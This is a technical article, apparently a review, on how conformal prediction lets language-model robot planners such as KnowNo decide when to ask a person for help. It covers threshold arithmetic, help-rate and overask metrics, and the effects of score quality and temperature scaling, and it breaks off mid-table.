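# Help-request rates and the quality of confidence scores in conformal robot planners

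## How a planner uses conformal prediction to decide when to ask

Some robots take instructions in ordinary language and use a large language model, a program trained to predict text, to choose their next action. The model reads a description of the scene and the instruction, then writes a step such as "put the apple in the compost bin", and separate control software moves the arm. These plans can go wrong for two reasons. The model may assign high confidence to a wrong step, or the instruction may fit several actions. For example, "place the bowl in the microwave" does not specify which bowl to use when a plastic bowl and a metal bowl are both on the counter. A person could easily resolve either problem if the robot asked. But a robot that asks about everything saves no work, so the planner needs a rule for when to ask.

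Conformal prediction offers such a rule. It is a statistical method that uses past labelled cases to turn scores into sets that contain the right answer at a chosen rate. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) applied it to planning with language models in *Robots That Ask For Help*, for the first time as far as they knew, and called their system KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"). Later systems build on KnowNo. *Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) lists one that improves the model's reasoning before calibration, one for teams of robots, and one that trains the model further so that the robot needs less help. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, still gives the asking rule in its 2023 form.

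### From an instruction to five scores

KnowNo prompts the model twice. The first prompt contains the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples from other scenes, and the model responds with four candidate actions that differ in meaning. Software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", then shuffles the five and letters them A to E. The second prompt contains this list and an instruction to answer with the letter of the correct option. A language model generates text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probabilities it assigns to the five letters here are the scores.

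The planner uses the probability of each option's letter rather than of the whole sentence describing the action, because a sentence's probability shrinks with every added word and a long correct action could score lower than a short wrong one. A letter is one token however long the action is. The options are shuffled because models sometimes give higher probability to particular letters regardless of the actions attached to them. The fifth option, "not listed", ensures that the list always contains a right answer, since it is correct whenever the other four are all wrong.

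KnowNo measures how high the model's scores for right answers tend to be and sets the cut-off accordingly. It does not correct the scores themselves, so a score of 0.6 still need not mean that the model is right six times in ten.

### Computing the threshold

The measurement needs a calibration set, which is a collection of scenarios in which someone has marked the option the user wants. Ren and colleagues sampled 400 scenarios for each experiment. Those for a mobile robot in an office kitchen included plain requests ("Bring me a Coke"), underspecified ones ("Put the Coke in the drawer", when there are two drawers) and some in which a wrong guess could do damage. For tasks with a single decision, labelling all 400 took about an hour and a half.

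The calculation then runs as follows.

1. In each of the N calibration cases, take the true-option score, meaning the score the model gave to the action the user wants, and subtract it from 1. The result is the case's nonconformity. It is large when the model gave the right action little weight.
2. Choose a target success rate, written 1 − ε. For a target of 85%, ε is 0.15.
3. Find q̂, the ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉/N quantile of the nonconformities. The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean "round up". In practice one sorts the nonconformities from lowest to highest and counts up to position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉.
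4. The threshold is 1 − q̂. In a new scenario, every option whose score is at least 1 − q̂ enters the prediction set.

A made-up example with nine calibration cases shows the arithmetic. Suppose the true-option scores, from best to worst, are 0.93, 0.88, 0.81, 0.74, 0.66, 0.52, 0.40, 0.21 and 0.09, and the target is 80%. Then (9+1) × 0.8 is 8, so q̂ is the eighth-lowest nonconformity, 1 − 0.21 = 0.79, and the threshold is 0.21. With 400 cases and a target of 85% the position is 341, and the threshold sits at the 341st-highest true-option score, with 59 cases below it. (Ren and colleagues calibrate to a slightly stricter level than the user's target, as a margin against an unlucky draw of 400.)

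Counting to that exact position controls coverage, the share of cases in which the prediction set contains the right action. Suppose a new, tenth case comes from the same source as the nine. Nothing distinguishes it from the others in advance, so its nonconformity is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking. The set contains its right action exactly when that nonconformity is among the lowest eight, which has an eight in ten chance of happening. The formula includes the "+1" because the new case has to count among the rest.

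Coverage also doesn't run far above the target, so the method doesn't reach it by being very conservative. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an upper limit of 1 − ε + 1/(N+1) when no scores are tied. With 400 calibration cases, that limit is about a quarter of a percentage point above the target of 1 − ε.

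### One option means act, several mean ask

The robot now counts. If the prediction set holds exactly one option, it carries that option out. If the set holds more than one, it asks a person to choose among them. (An empty set, which can arise when no option reaches the threshold, also sends the robot to the person.)

The conference version of *Robots That Ask For Help* works through the bowl request from above. The four actions and their scores are:

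| Candidate action | Score | At least 0.21? |
|---|---|---|
| Put plastic bowl in microwave | 0.44 | Yes |
| Put metal bowl in microwave | 0.41 | Yes |
| Put plastic bowl in recycling bin | 0.08 | No |
| Put metal bowl in landfill bin | 0.03 | No |

The threshold is 0.21. (The paper's diagram labels this number the "quantile", but under the formula it is 1 − q̂, where q̂ is 0.79.) Two options pass, so the robot asks "Which one, plastic or metal?", and the person answers that they mean the plastic one. The question leaves out the two bins because their scores fall below the threshold. The rule does not mark the metal bowl as a hazard. The robot asks because two options passed, and if only the metal bowl had passed, the robot would have put it in the microwave.

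A second request from the same paper looks ambiguous, but the robot doesn't ask for help. The counter holds an apple and a dirty sponge, and the user adds, "It is rotten. Can you dispose of it?" The model gives 0.56 to putting the apple in the compost bin, 0.20 to putting the sponge in the landfill bin, and less to everything else. With a threshold of 0.21, only the apple option remains, so the robot goes ahead. Tech Briefs' *How do you make a robot smarter* also reports that this request triggers no question. If the model had given the sponge option 0.21, only 0.01 higher, the robot would have asked.

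The singleton rule can also let the robot act on an ambiguous request without asking. In one kitchen scenario, the user said "Put the soda in the drawer" without saying which soda or which drawer, and KnowNo's prediction set contained only one option, putting the Coke in the top drawer. This was what the user meant, but Ren and colleagues attributed the single option to the model's bias towards top drawers over middle ones. Because the rule tests scores and only indirectly tests for ambiguity, some of the robot's unaided successes will be lucky guesses.

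### From coverage to task success

The plan succeeds whenever the set contains the right action. If that action is the only one in the set, the robot performs it. If the set contains other options too, the robot asks, the person picks the right action, and the robot performs it. (If the right entry is "an option not listed here", the person supplies the action and the robot continues with that.) The plan fails when the right action is missing from the set, because either the robot acts on a single wrong option or the person finds nothing suitable on the menu and halts the operation. The coverage guarantee limits these failures to a share ε.

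When an instruction is ambiguous, the robot cannot verify which bowl the user means. *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) presents KnowNo as a way to bound the risk of failure without checking individual actions.

In the 2023 experiments, success rates were close to their targets. With a target of 85%, the kitchen robot had the right plan in 87% of tasks and asked for help in 67%. Always acting on the top-scoring option without asking gave the right plan in only 62%. In a two-armed setup where every instruction was ambiguous, the robot had the right plan in 84% of tasks with the same target, and asked for help in 92%. Many kitchen tasks had more than one acceptable answer (either of two colas, say), and for these Ren and colleagues calibrated on the acceptable option with the highest score. For multi-step tasks, they calibrated on the lowest score that the correct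 option received at any step, so that the guarantee applies to the whole task rather than to each step.

The guarantee depends on assumptions that can fail. New scenarios must come from the same source as the calibration cases. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, derives coverage under exchangeability, which means roughly that the order of the cases carries no information. A robot calibrated in one kitchen loses the guarantee if it is moved to a workshop. The person must also answer truthfully and correctly, and the robot must perceive the scene and execute the chosen action reliably. In the kitchen tests, the robot's low-level actions worked only about 86% of the time, so although 87% of its plans were correct, it completed only 76% of tasks, well short of the target.

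Even when all of this holds, the guaranteed rate is an average over scenarios, not a rate for each kind of request. Angelopoulos and Bates note that sets built from this score tend to contain the correct answer less often than the guaranteed rate on hard subgroups and more often on easy ones. A robot that meets 85% overall may therefore do worse on instructions about drawers, for example.

### What the guarantee leaves to the score

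The guarantee does not assume a good model. The ranking argument requires only that the new case be equally likely to take any place in the order, which is true whether the scores are informative or worthless. Angelopoulos and Bates consider the extreme case, in which the scores are random noise. The prediction sets then become random samples of the options, just large enough to contain the right one at the required rate. With five options and an 85% target, each option would have an 85% chance of being included, so the average set would hold 4.25 options. The robot would still succeed as often as promised, but the person would make nearly all the choices.

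KnowNo's formal guarantee of a success rate holds for any confidence score, but its prediction sets are guaranteed to be as small as possible on average only if the scores equal the true probabilities of each option being right. Ren and colleagues suggest that large models may approximate this condition, but they did not establish that they do. Smaller sets also don't always mean fewer questions. When Ren and colleagues replaced their main model, Google's PaLM-2L, with a version trained further to follow instructions, the average set shrank from 2.22 options to 1.86, yet the robot needed help in 67% of tasks with either model. The average fell mostly because sets of three or four options became smaller, and the robot still has to ask when two options remain.

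The same experiment also tested OpenAI's GPT-3.5, whose scores were visibly worse. It favoured the letters D and E over A and B regardless of what they stood for. At the same 85% target, planning with either model was right in 87% of tasks, but the planner asked for help in 67% of tasks with PaLM-2L and 86% with GPT-3.5. The theory predicts this direction, with weaker scores leading to more requests for help but not to a lower success rate. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the size of the difference is a poor guide to current models.

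## Counting help requests and separating needed from needless ones

An evaluator cannot tell from a help rate of 67% whether the robot asked about the right tasks. That requires counting the requests and comparing each one with what the instruction left unspecified. Papers on these planners use several measures for this, and even among those that sound interchangeable, one can rise while another falls.

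### Mean set size is not help rate

Mean set size is the average number of options in the prediction set. *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* (2016) lists it as the "N criterion" (N for number), for which smaller values are better. Ren and colleagues designed KnowNo to minimize it, defining minimal help as showing the person as few options as possible on average. The help rate is the share of cases in which the robot asks for help. A set of two options and a set of five each cause one interruption, so mean set size can change while the help rate stays the same.

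Suppose two planners face ten tasks each:

| Planner | Prediction sets | Mean set size | Help rate (per task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Eight of one option, two of five | 1.8 | 20% |
| Second | Three of one option, seven of two | 1.7 | 70% |

The second planner has smaller sets but asks for help three and a half times as often. Its questions are shorter, with two options instead of five, so mean set size partly reflects the burden on the person, but it doesn't measure how often the robot interrupts.

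The same reversal appears in KnowNo's 2023 results. In a simulated task of moving blocks and bowls, with an 85% target, instructions vague about direction ("next to") led to an average of 2.23 options and help requests in 69% of tasks, while instructions vague about number ("a few blocks") led to a slightly smaller average, 2.17, but requests in 79%. Ren and colleagues left maximising single-option sets to future work. Wang, Sun and Dobriban pursued this in *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) for image classification and multiple-choice questions. Their method produced more single-option sets, sometimes by over 20%, with little change in average set size.

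The help rate also depends on the rule for when the robot asks. *ENCP* (2026) tested a simulated agent that navigates by written instructions under different asking rules. When the agent asked only if its prediction set contained more than 15 actions, the ask rate was 6.4% and it succeeded in 76.9% of episodes. When it asked whenever the set did not contain exactly one action, the ask rate was 68.7% and it succeeded in 98.8%. The simulator acted as the helper and always supplied the right action. Help rates are therefore comparable only between robots that follow the same asking rule.

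### Steps, whole tasks and empty sets

A robot that plans in several steps has two help rates, one per step and one per task. Ren and colleagues had a robot arm sort three toy food items onto two plates, with a 75% target. It asked for help at 58% of steps and at least once in 92% of trials. The gap was wider in *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025), which tested a planner in a simulated grid world with a 95% target. The planner asked at only 9.7% of steps, but its "verification rate", the share of missions with no request, was 49.8%, so it asked for help at least once in about half the missions.

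Papers also differ on whether an empty prediction set counts as a help request. KnowNo's robot asks for help when the set is empty as well as when it contains several options. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) uses the same rule but defines the help rate as the share of cases with more than one option, so it leaves out requests made when the set is empty. *CoFineLLM* has the same mismatch between its rule and its help rate. *AmbiK* (Ivanova, Bakaeva and colleagues, 2025), a dataset of kitchen instructions, also counts only sets with more than one option. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* describes KnowNo's rule for one action and for several but omits the empty case.

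How much this mismatch matters depends on the threshold. KnowNo's five scores add up to 1, so two options can both reach the threshold only if it is 0.5 or lower, and all five can fall below it only if it is above 0.2. With the threshold of 0.21 from the bowl example, an empty set would require five almost equal scores. With a threshold of 0.6, no set could contain two options, so every request would come from an empty set and the narrower help rate would be zero however often the robot asked. Thresholds rise when the model gives right actions high scores, so the mismatch should matter more with better models. *Conformal Prediction in Multi-User Settings* (2023) avoids the problem by defining the share of empty sets and the share of sets with more than one option as separate measures.

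### What makes a request needless

Suppose the user asks for "the soda" and the prediction set holds a Coke, a Sprite and an apple. The robot asks, the person picks the Coke, and the evaluator records a success and one request. But the apple had no place in the question. Liang and colleagues use this case to argue that success rate and help rate are not enough. They also point out that a good planner should ask whenever an instruction is ambiguous, so a low help rate is not necessarily a good one. They add six measures:

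| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Overask rate | Unambiguous tasks in which the robot asks, divided by all unambiguous tasks | Questions that the robot should have asked but didn't |
| Overstep rate | Wrong unaided decisions, divided by all unaided decisions | Needless questions, and questions with bad options |
| Exact set rate | Prediction sets equal to the set of all valid options, divided by all sets | Whether the error was an extra option or a missing one |
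| Non-compliant contamination rate | Sets with at least one option that departs from the instruction, divided by all sets | Valid options missing from the set |
| Unsafe contamination rate | Sets with at least one potentially unsafe option, divided by all sets | Whether the robot would act on that option or only ask about it |
| Unsafe rate | Cases in which the robot would carry out an unsafe action without asking, divided by all cases | Unsafe options that appear in questions |

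The overask and overstep rates should be read together. A robot that always asks has an overask rate of 100%, and its overstep rate is undefined because it makes no unaided decisions. A robot that never asks has an overask rate of zero, and all its errors count as oversteps. The exact set rate is harder to improve by asking more or less, since it requires a single option for a clear instruction and the full list for an ambiguous one. It also penalizes one superfluous option as much as three.

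An option can follow an instruction and still be unsafe, such as putting a metal bowl in the microwave when told to "place the bowl in the microwave". When Liang and colleagues ran KnowNo with GPT-4 Turbo on safety-critical scenarios only, 64% of its prediction sets contained an unsafe option and 28% contained a non-compliant one, so at least 36% contained an unsafe option but no non-compliant one. On a broader test set, the unsafe contamination rate (the share of sets containing an unsafe option) was 7.0%, so the rate depends as much on the mix of tasks as on the planner.

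The overask rate depends on someone labelling each task as ambiguous or not, and researchers disagree about the labels. Ren and colleagues treat the choice between a metal and a plastic bowl for the microwave as ambiguous. Liang and colleagues list it among instructions that become clear once safety is considered, so by their label KnowNo's question "Which one, plastic or metal?" is a needless request.

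Ivanova and colleagues judge whether a robot should ask for help by the kind of knowledge that would resolve the ambiguity. *AmbiK* contains 1,000 pairs of kitchen instructions, each with a clear and an ambiguous version for the same scene. In one pair, the clear version says to pour coffee into "a ceramic mug" and the ambiguous one says only "a mug", with a glass and a ceramic mug in the scene. This pair is among the 42% that depend on the user's preference, where the robot should always ask. In another 42.5%, common sense should usually settle the question, such as whether to wash vegetables before making a salad, and a robot that keeps asking is a nuisance. The remaining 15.5% concern safety. The robot should limit its questions there too, but Ivanova and colleagues consider an obvious question more tolerable in these cases.

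### The requests behind one published comparison

Liang and colleagues report percentages, but one of their tables has enough of them to work out approximate counts. It compares KnowNo with introspective planning, which retrieves reasoning examples before scoring, on 200 test tasks from Mobile Manipulation, a dataset of office-kitchen requests modelled on KnowNo's. In this comparison, both methods use GPT-4 Turbo (a version from November 2023) and conformal prediction with an 85% target, and both succeed in 83.0% of tasks.

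On 200 tasks, a help rate of 72.0% is 144 requests, and 60.5% is 121. Converting the overask rates to counts requires the number of unambiguous tasks, which the table does not give. That number appears to be 63, because the only four overask rates in the table, 47.6%, 23.8%, 11.1% and 3.2%, match 30, 15, 7 and 2 out of 63. A total of 126 would produce the same percentages, but then introspective planning would have made 117 requests on only 74 ambiguous tasks. The counts that follow are inferred from rounded percentages, and Liang and colleagues did not publish them.

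| | KnowNo | Introspective planning |
|---|---|---|
| Requests in 200 tasks | 144 | 121 |
| Requests on the 63 unambiguous tasks | 30 | 2 |
| Requests on the 137 ambiguous tasks | 114 | 119 |
| Unaided decisions | 56 | 79 |
| Oversteps | 21 | 20 |
| Exact sets | 74 | 107 |
| Successes | 166 | 166 |

Introspective planning makes 23 fewer help requests than KnowNo overall, with 28 fewer needless requests and 5 more on ambiguous tasks. The 5 extra requests could easily be due to chance in a sample of this size, but the drop of 28 eliminates nearly all of KnowNo's needless requests.

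The help rate alone is a poor measure of whether a planner asks for help on the right tasks. A planner that asked about every ambiguous task and no others would have a help rate of 68.5%. KnowNo's 72.0% is closer to that figure than introspective planning's 60.5%, but KnowNo asks 30 needless questions and fails to ask about 23 ambiguous tasks, while introspective planning asks 2 needless questions and fails to ask about 18 ambiguous tasks.

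The overstep rate can also mislead. KnowNo oversteps in 21 tasks and introspective planning in 20, so the counts are nearly equal. The rate still falls from 37.5% to 25.3%, because introspective planning acts alone in 23 more tasks and the denominator is therefore larger.

Each method also fails in 34 tasks. If no prediction set was empty, the robot acted without asking in at most 21 of KnowNo's failures and 20 of introspective planning's. In the rest, at least 13 and 14 respectively, it asked for help but the right action was not among the options. These requests interrupted the person without helping, and neither the overask rate nor the overstep rate counts them when the instruction was ambiguous.

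In *AmbiK*, Ivanova and colleagues tested KnowNo on models from GPT-3.5 to Llama-3-8B, which dates from 2024. They did not test introspective planning, so the paper does not repeat this comparison on newer models.

The same arithmetic fails on Liang and colleagues' results for Safe Mobile Manipulation, a version of the dataset with more hazards. The overask rates there are consistent with about 78 unambiguous tasks, which leaves about 122 ambiguous ones. Introspective planning without conformal prediction has a help rate of 67.5%, or 135 requests, and an overask rate of zero. All 135 requests would therefore have to fall on ambiguous tasks, which is more than the number of such tasks. The other four methods without conformal prediction also have too many requests for the number of ambiguous tasks, by smaller margins. Some of these rates must use a different denominator or labelling from the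 one the definitions imply, so the table can't reliably be used to count needless requests.

### When a low help rate is a fault

A planner can get a low help rate by guessing when it should ask, as KnowNo did with the instruction "Put the soda in the drawer". The counter held a Sprite, a Coke and a bag of chips, and the model listed four actions, one for each soda in each drawer. All four fit the instruction, but because the model was biased towards top drawers, the prediction set contained only the Coke in the top drawer. KnowNo therefore acted without asking, and its guess happened to be right. A baseline called Simple Set, which adds up the highest scores until they reach a chosen total, kept three of the four actions and asked for help.

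KnowNo did better here on success and help rate, but nothing in the instruction pointed to the top drawer. In Ren and colleagues' setup, a user who says only "the drawer" is equally likely to mean either one, so a planner that always picks the top drawer will be wrong about half the time. The coverage guarantee allows these failures as long as they stay within the overall share ε.

The drawer case counts as an error in the exact set rate, because three valid options are missing. It doesn't count toward the overask rate, because the task is ambiguous. Whether it counts as an overstep is less clear. Liang and colleagues' formula counts decisions in which the robot is "certain but wrong", which would leave out a lucky guess, but their description also mentions "over-confident" options. Their Mobile Manipulation results suggest that they did count some lucky guesses. With GPT-4 Turbo, a prompting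 method called Auto-CoT failed in 6 of the 200 tasks, yet its overstep rate of 19.3% corresponds to about 11 of its 56 unaided decisions.

A prediction set with only one option is not always a mistake when several options would fit. Another of KnowNo's kitchen users said "Bring me a fruit" with an apple and an orange on the counter, and the prediction set held only the apple. Either fruit was acceptable, so asking would have gained nothing, though the exact set rate would still count this as an error. The wording alone doesn't distinguish this case from the drawer case. To judge whether a question was needed, the evaluator has to know whether the user cares which option the robot picks.

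*When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) favours caution. Its system uses a vision-language model to check a robot's possible actions, and its calibration score penalises the model for leaving any suitable option out of the prediction set. This makes the robot more likely to ask about all the plausible choices rather than guess what the user left unsaid. For a request like the drawer one, the higher help rate is intended.

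Without conformal prediction, a planner can have both a low help rate and a low success rate. When Liang and colleagues ran the Mobile Manipulation tasks on GPT-3.5, Auto-CoT asked for help on 41.0% of tasks, the lowest rate of the seven methods, and almost never asked needlessly. It also had the lowest success rate, 71.5%, and 66.1% of its unaided decisions were oversteps.

Testing a planner separately on clear and ambiguous instructions shows how often it asks for help with each. Liang and colleagues did this for KnowNo, with 200 instructions of each kind. With GPT-3.5, it asked for help on 67.0% of the unambiguous instructions and 86.5% of the ambiguous ones. With GPT-4 Turbo, it asked on 36.5% and 85.5%. Almost all of the drop in requests with the stronger model was on instructions that needed no question.

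## How score quality sets the help rate

Two numbers decide whether a prediction set holds several options, so the drop in KnowNo's needless questions with GPT-4 Turbo must come from one or both of them. One is the runner-up score, the second-highest score among the options in the task at hand. The other is the threshold, which the calibration set fixed before the task arrived. Every option that reaches the threshold enters the set, so the set holds at least two options exactly when

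runner-up score ≥ 1 − q̂.

The third, fourth and fifth scores make the question longer or shorter, but they have no effect on whether the robot asks it. This is probably why the instruction-tuned version of PaLM-2L produced smaller sets but no fewer requests. (Requests from empty sets come up again below.)

*Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* expresses the same relation with p-values instead of a threshold. An option's p-value is roughly the share of calibration cases in which the true option scored no higher than this option. An option enters the set if its p-value is above ε, so the robot asks for help when the second-largest p-value in a task, which the paper calls the "unconfidence", is above ε. If the unconfidence is 0.3, the robot asks at every target above 70% and at no lower target.

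### Hard cases cause requests in easy ones

The threshold depends on the lowest true-option scores in the calibration set. Position ⌈(N+1)(1−ε)⌉ among the nonconformities corresponds to the ⌊(N+1)ε⌋-th lowest true-option score, where ⌊ ⌋ means "round down". With 19 calibration cases and ε = 0.2, (19+1) × 0.2 is 4, so the threshold is the fourth-lowest true-option score.

Suppose two imaginary planners, A and B, are each calibrated on 19 cases. A's four lowest scores for the true option are 0.05, 0.08, 0.12 and 0.15, and B's are 0.20, 0.25, 0.30 and 0.40. Their scores on the other 15 cases are identical and all above 0.40. At an 80% target, the threshold is the fourth-lowest score, which is 0.15 for A and 0.40 for B.

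Both planners now receive the same ten new tasks, with runner-up scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.18, 0.22, 0.28, 0.30, 0.35, 0.38, 0.42 and 0.45. (Assume that the top score is at least 0.40 each time, so that no set is empty.) Eight of the ten runner-ups reach 0.15, but only two reach 0.40. Stricter targets move both thresholds further down:

| Target success rate | A's threshold | A asks in | B's threshold | B asks in |
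|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.15 | 8 of 10 | 0.40 | 2 of 10 |
| 90% | 0.08 | 9 of 10 | 0.25 | 6 of 10 |
| 95% | 0.05 | 10 of 10 | 0.20 | 7 of 10 |

The two planners score the new tasks identically, so A's six extra questions at the 80% target come entirely from its poor scores on a few calibration cases. For example, a robot that is bad at sorting rubbish will ask more questions about fetching drinks.

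The help rate depends much more on the number of bad cases than on how bad they are. If A's three lowest scores all fell to 0.01, A would not ask for help more often at the 80% target, because the fourth-lowest score would still be 0.15. If that fourth score alone rose to 0.40, A would ask as rarely as B.

The example holds the runner-up scores fixed to isolate the effect of the threshold. In practice, a better model usually raises the threshold and also lowers the runner-up scores, because the five scores add up to 1 and any weight the model shifts to the right action comes out of the others.

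The relation also suggests how a bias towards certain letters leads to help requests. GPT-3.5 tended to score A and B low, and with shuffled options the right answer is A or B in about 40% of cases. The right answer would therefore score low in far more than the allowed 15% of cases, and the threshold would drop for every task, including those in which the right answer was D or E.

### Calibrated scores can still be useless

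The help rate depends on discrimination, which is how well the scores separate right options from wrong ones across scenarios. Better probability calibration does not necessarily mean fewer requests. Scores are calibrated in this sense if, for example, 60% of all options scored 0.6 are right. (This is unrelated to the calibration set used to compute the conformal threshold.)

For example, a model might give each of five shuffled options a score of 0.2. Each option is right one time in five, so the scores are perfectly calibrated. But every true option in the calibration set also scores 0.2, so the threshold is 0.2. All five options reach it in every task, and the robot always asks for help. Coverage is 100% whatever the target, because the rule can't drop some tied options and keep others.

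Suppose another model always gives the right action a score of 0.30 and each of the other four 0.175. The model is very poorly calibrated, because its top choice is always right but scores only 0.30. The threshold is also 0.30, and none of the other actions reach it, so the robot never asks for help.

Correcting the second model's confidence would therefore not reduce requests for help. More generally, applying the same strictly increasing transformation to every score in every scenario leaves all the prediction sets unchanged because, as *Criteria of efficiency for conformal prediction* explains, conformal sets depend only on the order of the scores. Suppose planner A squares all its scores without rescaling them. Its threshold falls from 0.15 to 0.0225, and the runner-up's score falls from 0.18 to 0.0324. That score is still above the threshold, so the robot still asks for help. Such a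 transformation can make a model's confidence scores more accurate, but the robot will ask exactly the same questions. If the transformation has flat stretches, the robot may ask more often, because an option that used to fall just short of the threshold can now tie with it.

Overall measures of discrimination are an imperfect guide to the help rate. A common one is the chance that a randomly chosen right option outscores a randomly chosen wrong one. This measure includes the third-, fourth- and fifth-ranked options, which never decide whether the robot asks for help, and it gives no special weight to the lowest true-option scores, which set the threshold. A more direct way to find a score's effect on the help rate is to compute the threshold and count the second-ranked options that reach it.

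### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling is the most common way to fix a model's probability calibration. A model computes a raw number for each option and converts these numbers into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides the raw numbers by a constant T before the conversion. A T above 1 flattens the probabilities and a T below 1 sharpens them. The result is the same as raising each probability to the power 1/T (squaring it, if T = 0.5) and dividing by the new total.

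It looks like an increasing transformation, and within one scenario it does keep the options in order. Across scenarios it need not, because the total that it divides by differs from one scenario to the next. Two scenarios with three options each are enough to show this:

| | First scenario | Second scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.55, 0.44, 0.01 |
| Total of the squares | 0.375 | 0.496 |
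| Scores after squaring and renormalising | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 0.61, 0.39, 0.00 |

Before scaling, the second scenario has the higher top score. Afterwards the first one does. Suppose the first is a calibration case whose top option is right, and it supplies the threshold both before and after. In the second scenario the robot originally acts alone, since 0.55 reaches 0.50 and 0.44 does not. After scaling, the top score of 0.61 falls short of 0.67, the set is empty, and the robot asks. (With only two options this can't happen, because each scenario's top score then determines everything else.)

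So temperature scaling can change the help rate, but the arithmetic alone doesn't determine whether the rate rises or falls. Two studies from 2024 measured how temperature scaling affects set size, but they tested classifiers, which choose among fixed labels, and not robot planners.

Dabah and Tirer (2024), in *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers*, tested six combinations of image classifier and dataset. They chose each temperature on images kept separate from the conformal calibration set, which is necessary to preserve the coverage guarantee. The classifiers were overconfident, and the best temperatures ranged from 1.02 to 1.80. With the same threshold rule as KnowNo and a 90% target, temperature scaling changed the average set size by at most 0.07 labels across the six combinations. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the average went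 from 1.95 labels to 1.92 for one classifier and from 2.73 to 2.76 for another.

Dabah and Tirer got a very different result with adaptive prediction sets (APS), a rule that scores each label by adding up the probabilities from the most likely label down to that one. One classifier's average APS set grew from 5.31 labels to 9.14 after temperature scaling.

Xi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Does confidence calibration improve conformal prediction?*, also found that better calibration went with larger sets for all six calibration methods, including temperature scaling. On a dataset with 100 kinds of image, temperature scaling cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 8.79 percentage points to 3.62, and the average APS set grew from 4.91 labels to 6.69.

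For the threshold rule, Xi and colleagues found no clear pattern in how temperature scaling affects set size. Scaling raised the average from 2.23 labels to 2.34 for one classifier, but lowered it from 1.88 to 1.83 for a second and from 1.68 to 1.65 for a third. The sets were typically smallest near a temperature of 1, which means no scaling, and low temperatures tended to enlarge them. Xi and colleagues warn that their main conclusions do not extend to this rule.

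The two papers agree well enough to discourage anyone from using temperature scaling to cut requests. They are weaker evidence on how much it could change them, since both measured average set size, and the classifiers were much older and smaller than today's language models. (Xi and colleagues did include text classifiers built on two language models, BERT and the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-Neo, but their main tests on those used APS and a variant of it.)

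### When the threshold collapses

A planner can have good scores in nearly every task and still ask for help almost every time. Suppose a model gives the correct action a score close to zero in 10% of cases, perhaps because it is confidently wrong about what goes in the landfill bin. In a calibration set of 400 cases, 40 would have such a score.

With a 15% error allowance, the threshold is the 60th-lowest true-option score. This is above the scores in all 40 bad cases, so they don't lower it, and similar cases in use are among the failures the guarantee permits. With a 5% allowance, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score, which is one of the 40 and close to zero. Almost any runner-up reaches it, as do many of the remaining options, so the robot asks nearly every time and offers nearly everything on its list.

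A user who raises the target from 89% to 90% may see the help rate jump to almost 100%. At 89%, the threshold is the 44th-lowest score, which is safely above the bad cases. At 90%, it drops sharply to the 40th-lowest. Liang and colleagues warn of the same danger, saying that conformal prediction with a poor reasoner may produce very broad sets that include irrelevant or unsafe options.

The safety margin in KnowNo means that fewer bad cases are enough to cause the collapse. Ren and colleagues set the margin to give 99% confidence in the promised coverage. For an 85% target, their formula puts the threshold at the 44th-lowest score instead of the 60th-lowest. The planner still avoids the collapse with 40 bad cases, but it would collapse with 48 (12%), even though the user asked for only 85% coverage.

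Long tasks have the same effect. KnowNo calibrates on the lowest true-option score in each task, so a single bad step makes the whole task a bad case. Suppose 5% of steps are bad, independently of one another. Then 14.3% of three-step tasks contain at least one bad step, which is just within a 15% allowance before any safety margin. For four-step tasks the share is 18.5%, and the threshold collapses even though the model is no worse at any single step.

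Some scoring methods are especially prone to near-zero scores. Ensemble Set, one of Ren and colleagues' baselines, ran the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and scored each option by the share of runs that chose it. In some scenarios no run chose the right option, so that option scored exactly zero. Like Simple Set, Ensemble Set had no conformal threshold, and its success rate stopped improving beyond a certain level of help. If a planner applied the conformal rule to these scores, and the right option scored zero more often than the error allowance permits, the threshold would be zero. Every option would then meet the threshold, and the robot would succeed by showing the person the entire list each time.

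Flattening the scores with a higher temperature may not lower the help rate. It raises the right option's near-zero score, and the threshold with it, but it also raises the wrong options' low scores. It helps if the model never gives right answers near-zero scores, or at least does so in fewer cases than the error allowance covers.

### What perfect probabilities would achieve

Papers on robot planners often cite a theorem about the best possible score from Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman's *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (2016). The theorem assumes that we know p(y|x), the true probability that option y is right given everything observable about situation x. Of all the ways to form sets that leave out the right option in at most a fraction ε of cases, the one with the smallest average set keeps every option with p(y|x) ≥ t, where t is the ε quantile of the right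 options' probabilities. This is the same rule KnowNo uses, with the true probabilities as scores.

Adding an option to a set increases its size by one and adds coverage equal to the option's probability of being right. The way to reach the target coverage with the fewest options is therefore to add them in order of probability, highest first, across all scenarios until the sets reach the target. Sadinle and colleagues derive this result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which statisticians use to find the most powerful test at a given error rate. They also show that, under some further conditions, scores close to the true probabilities give sets close to the best ones.

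The theorem requires perfect probabilities, meaning the right probability in each situation. This is a much stronger requirement than calibration, which only requires the scores to be right on average over all the options that share them. The model that gives every option 0.2 is calibrated, but 0.2 is not the true probability of any option when the instruction is "Bring me a Coke" and the counter holds one Coke.

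It also minimises the wrong quantity for anyone who wants fewer interruptions. Liang and colleagues take the theorem to suggest that robots using conformal prediction need the least human intervention. That doesn't follow, even with perfect scores. Consider a robot with two kinds of task:

| Kind of task | Share of tasks | True probabilities of the five options |
|---|---|---|
| Murky | 20% | 0.40, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15, 0.15 |
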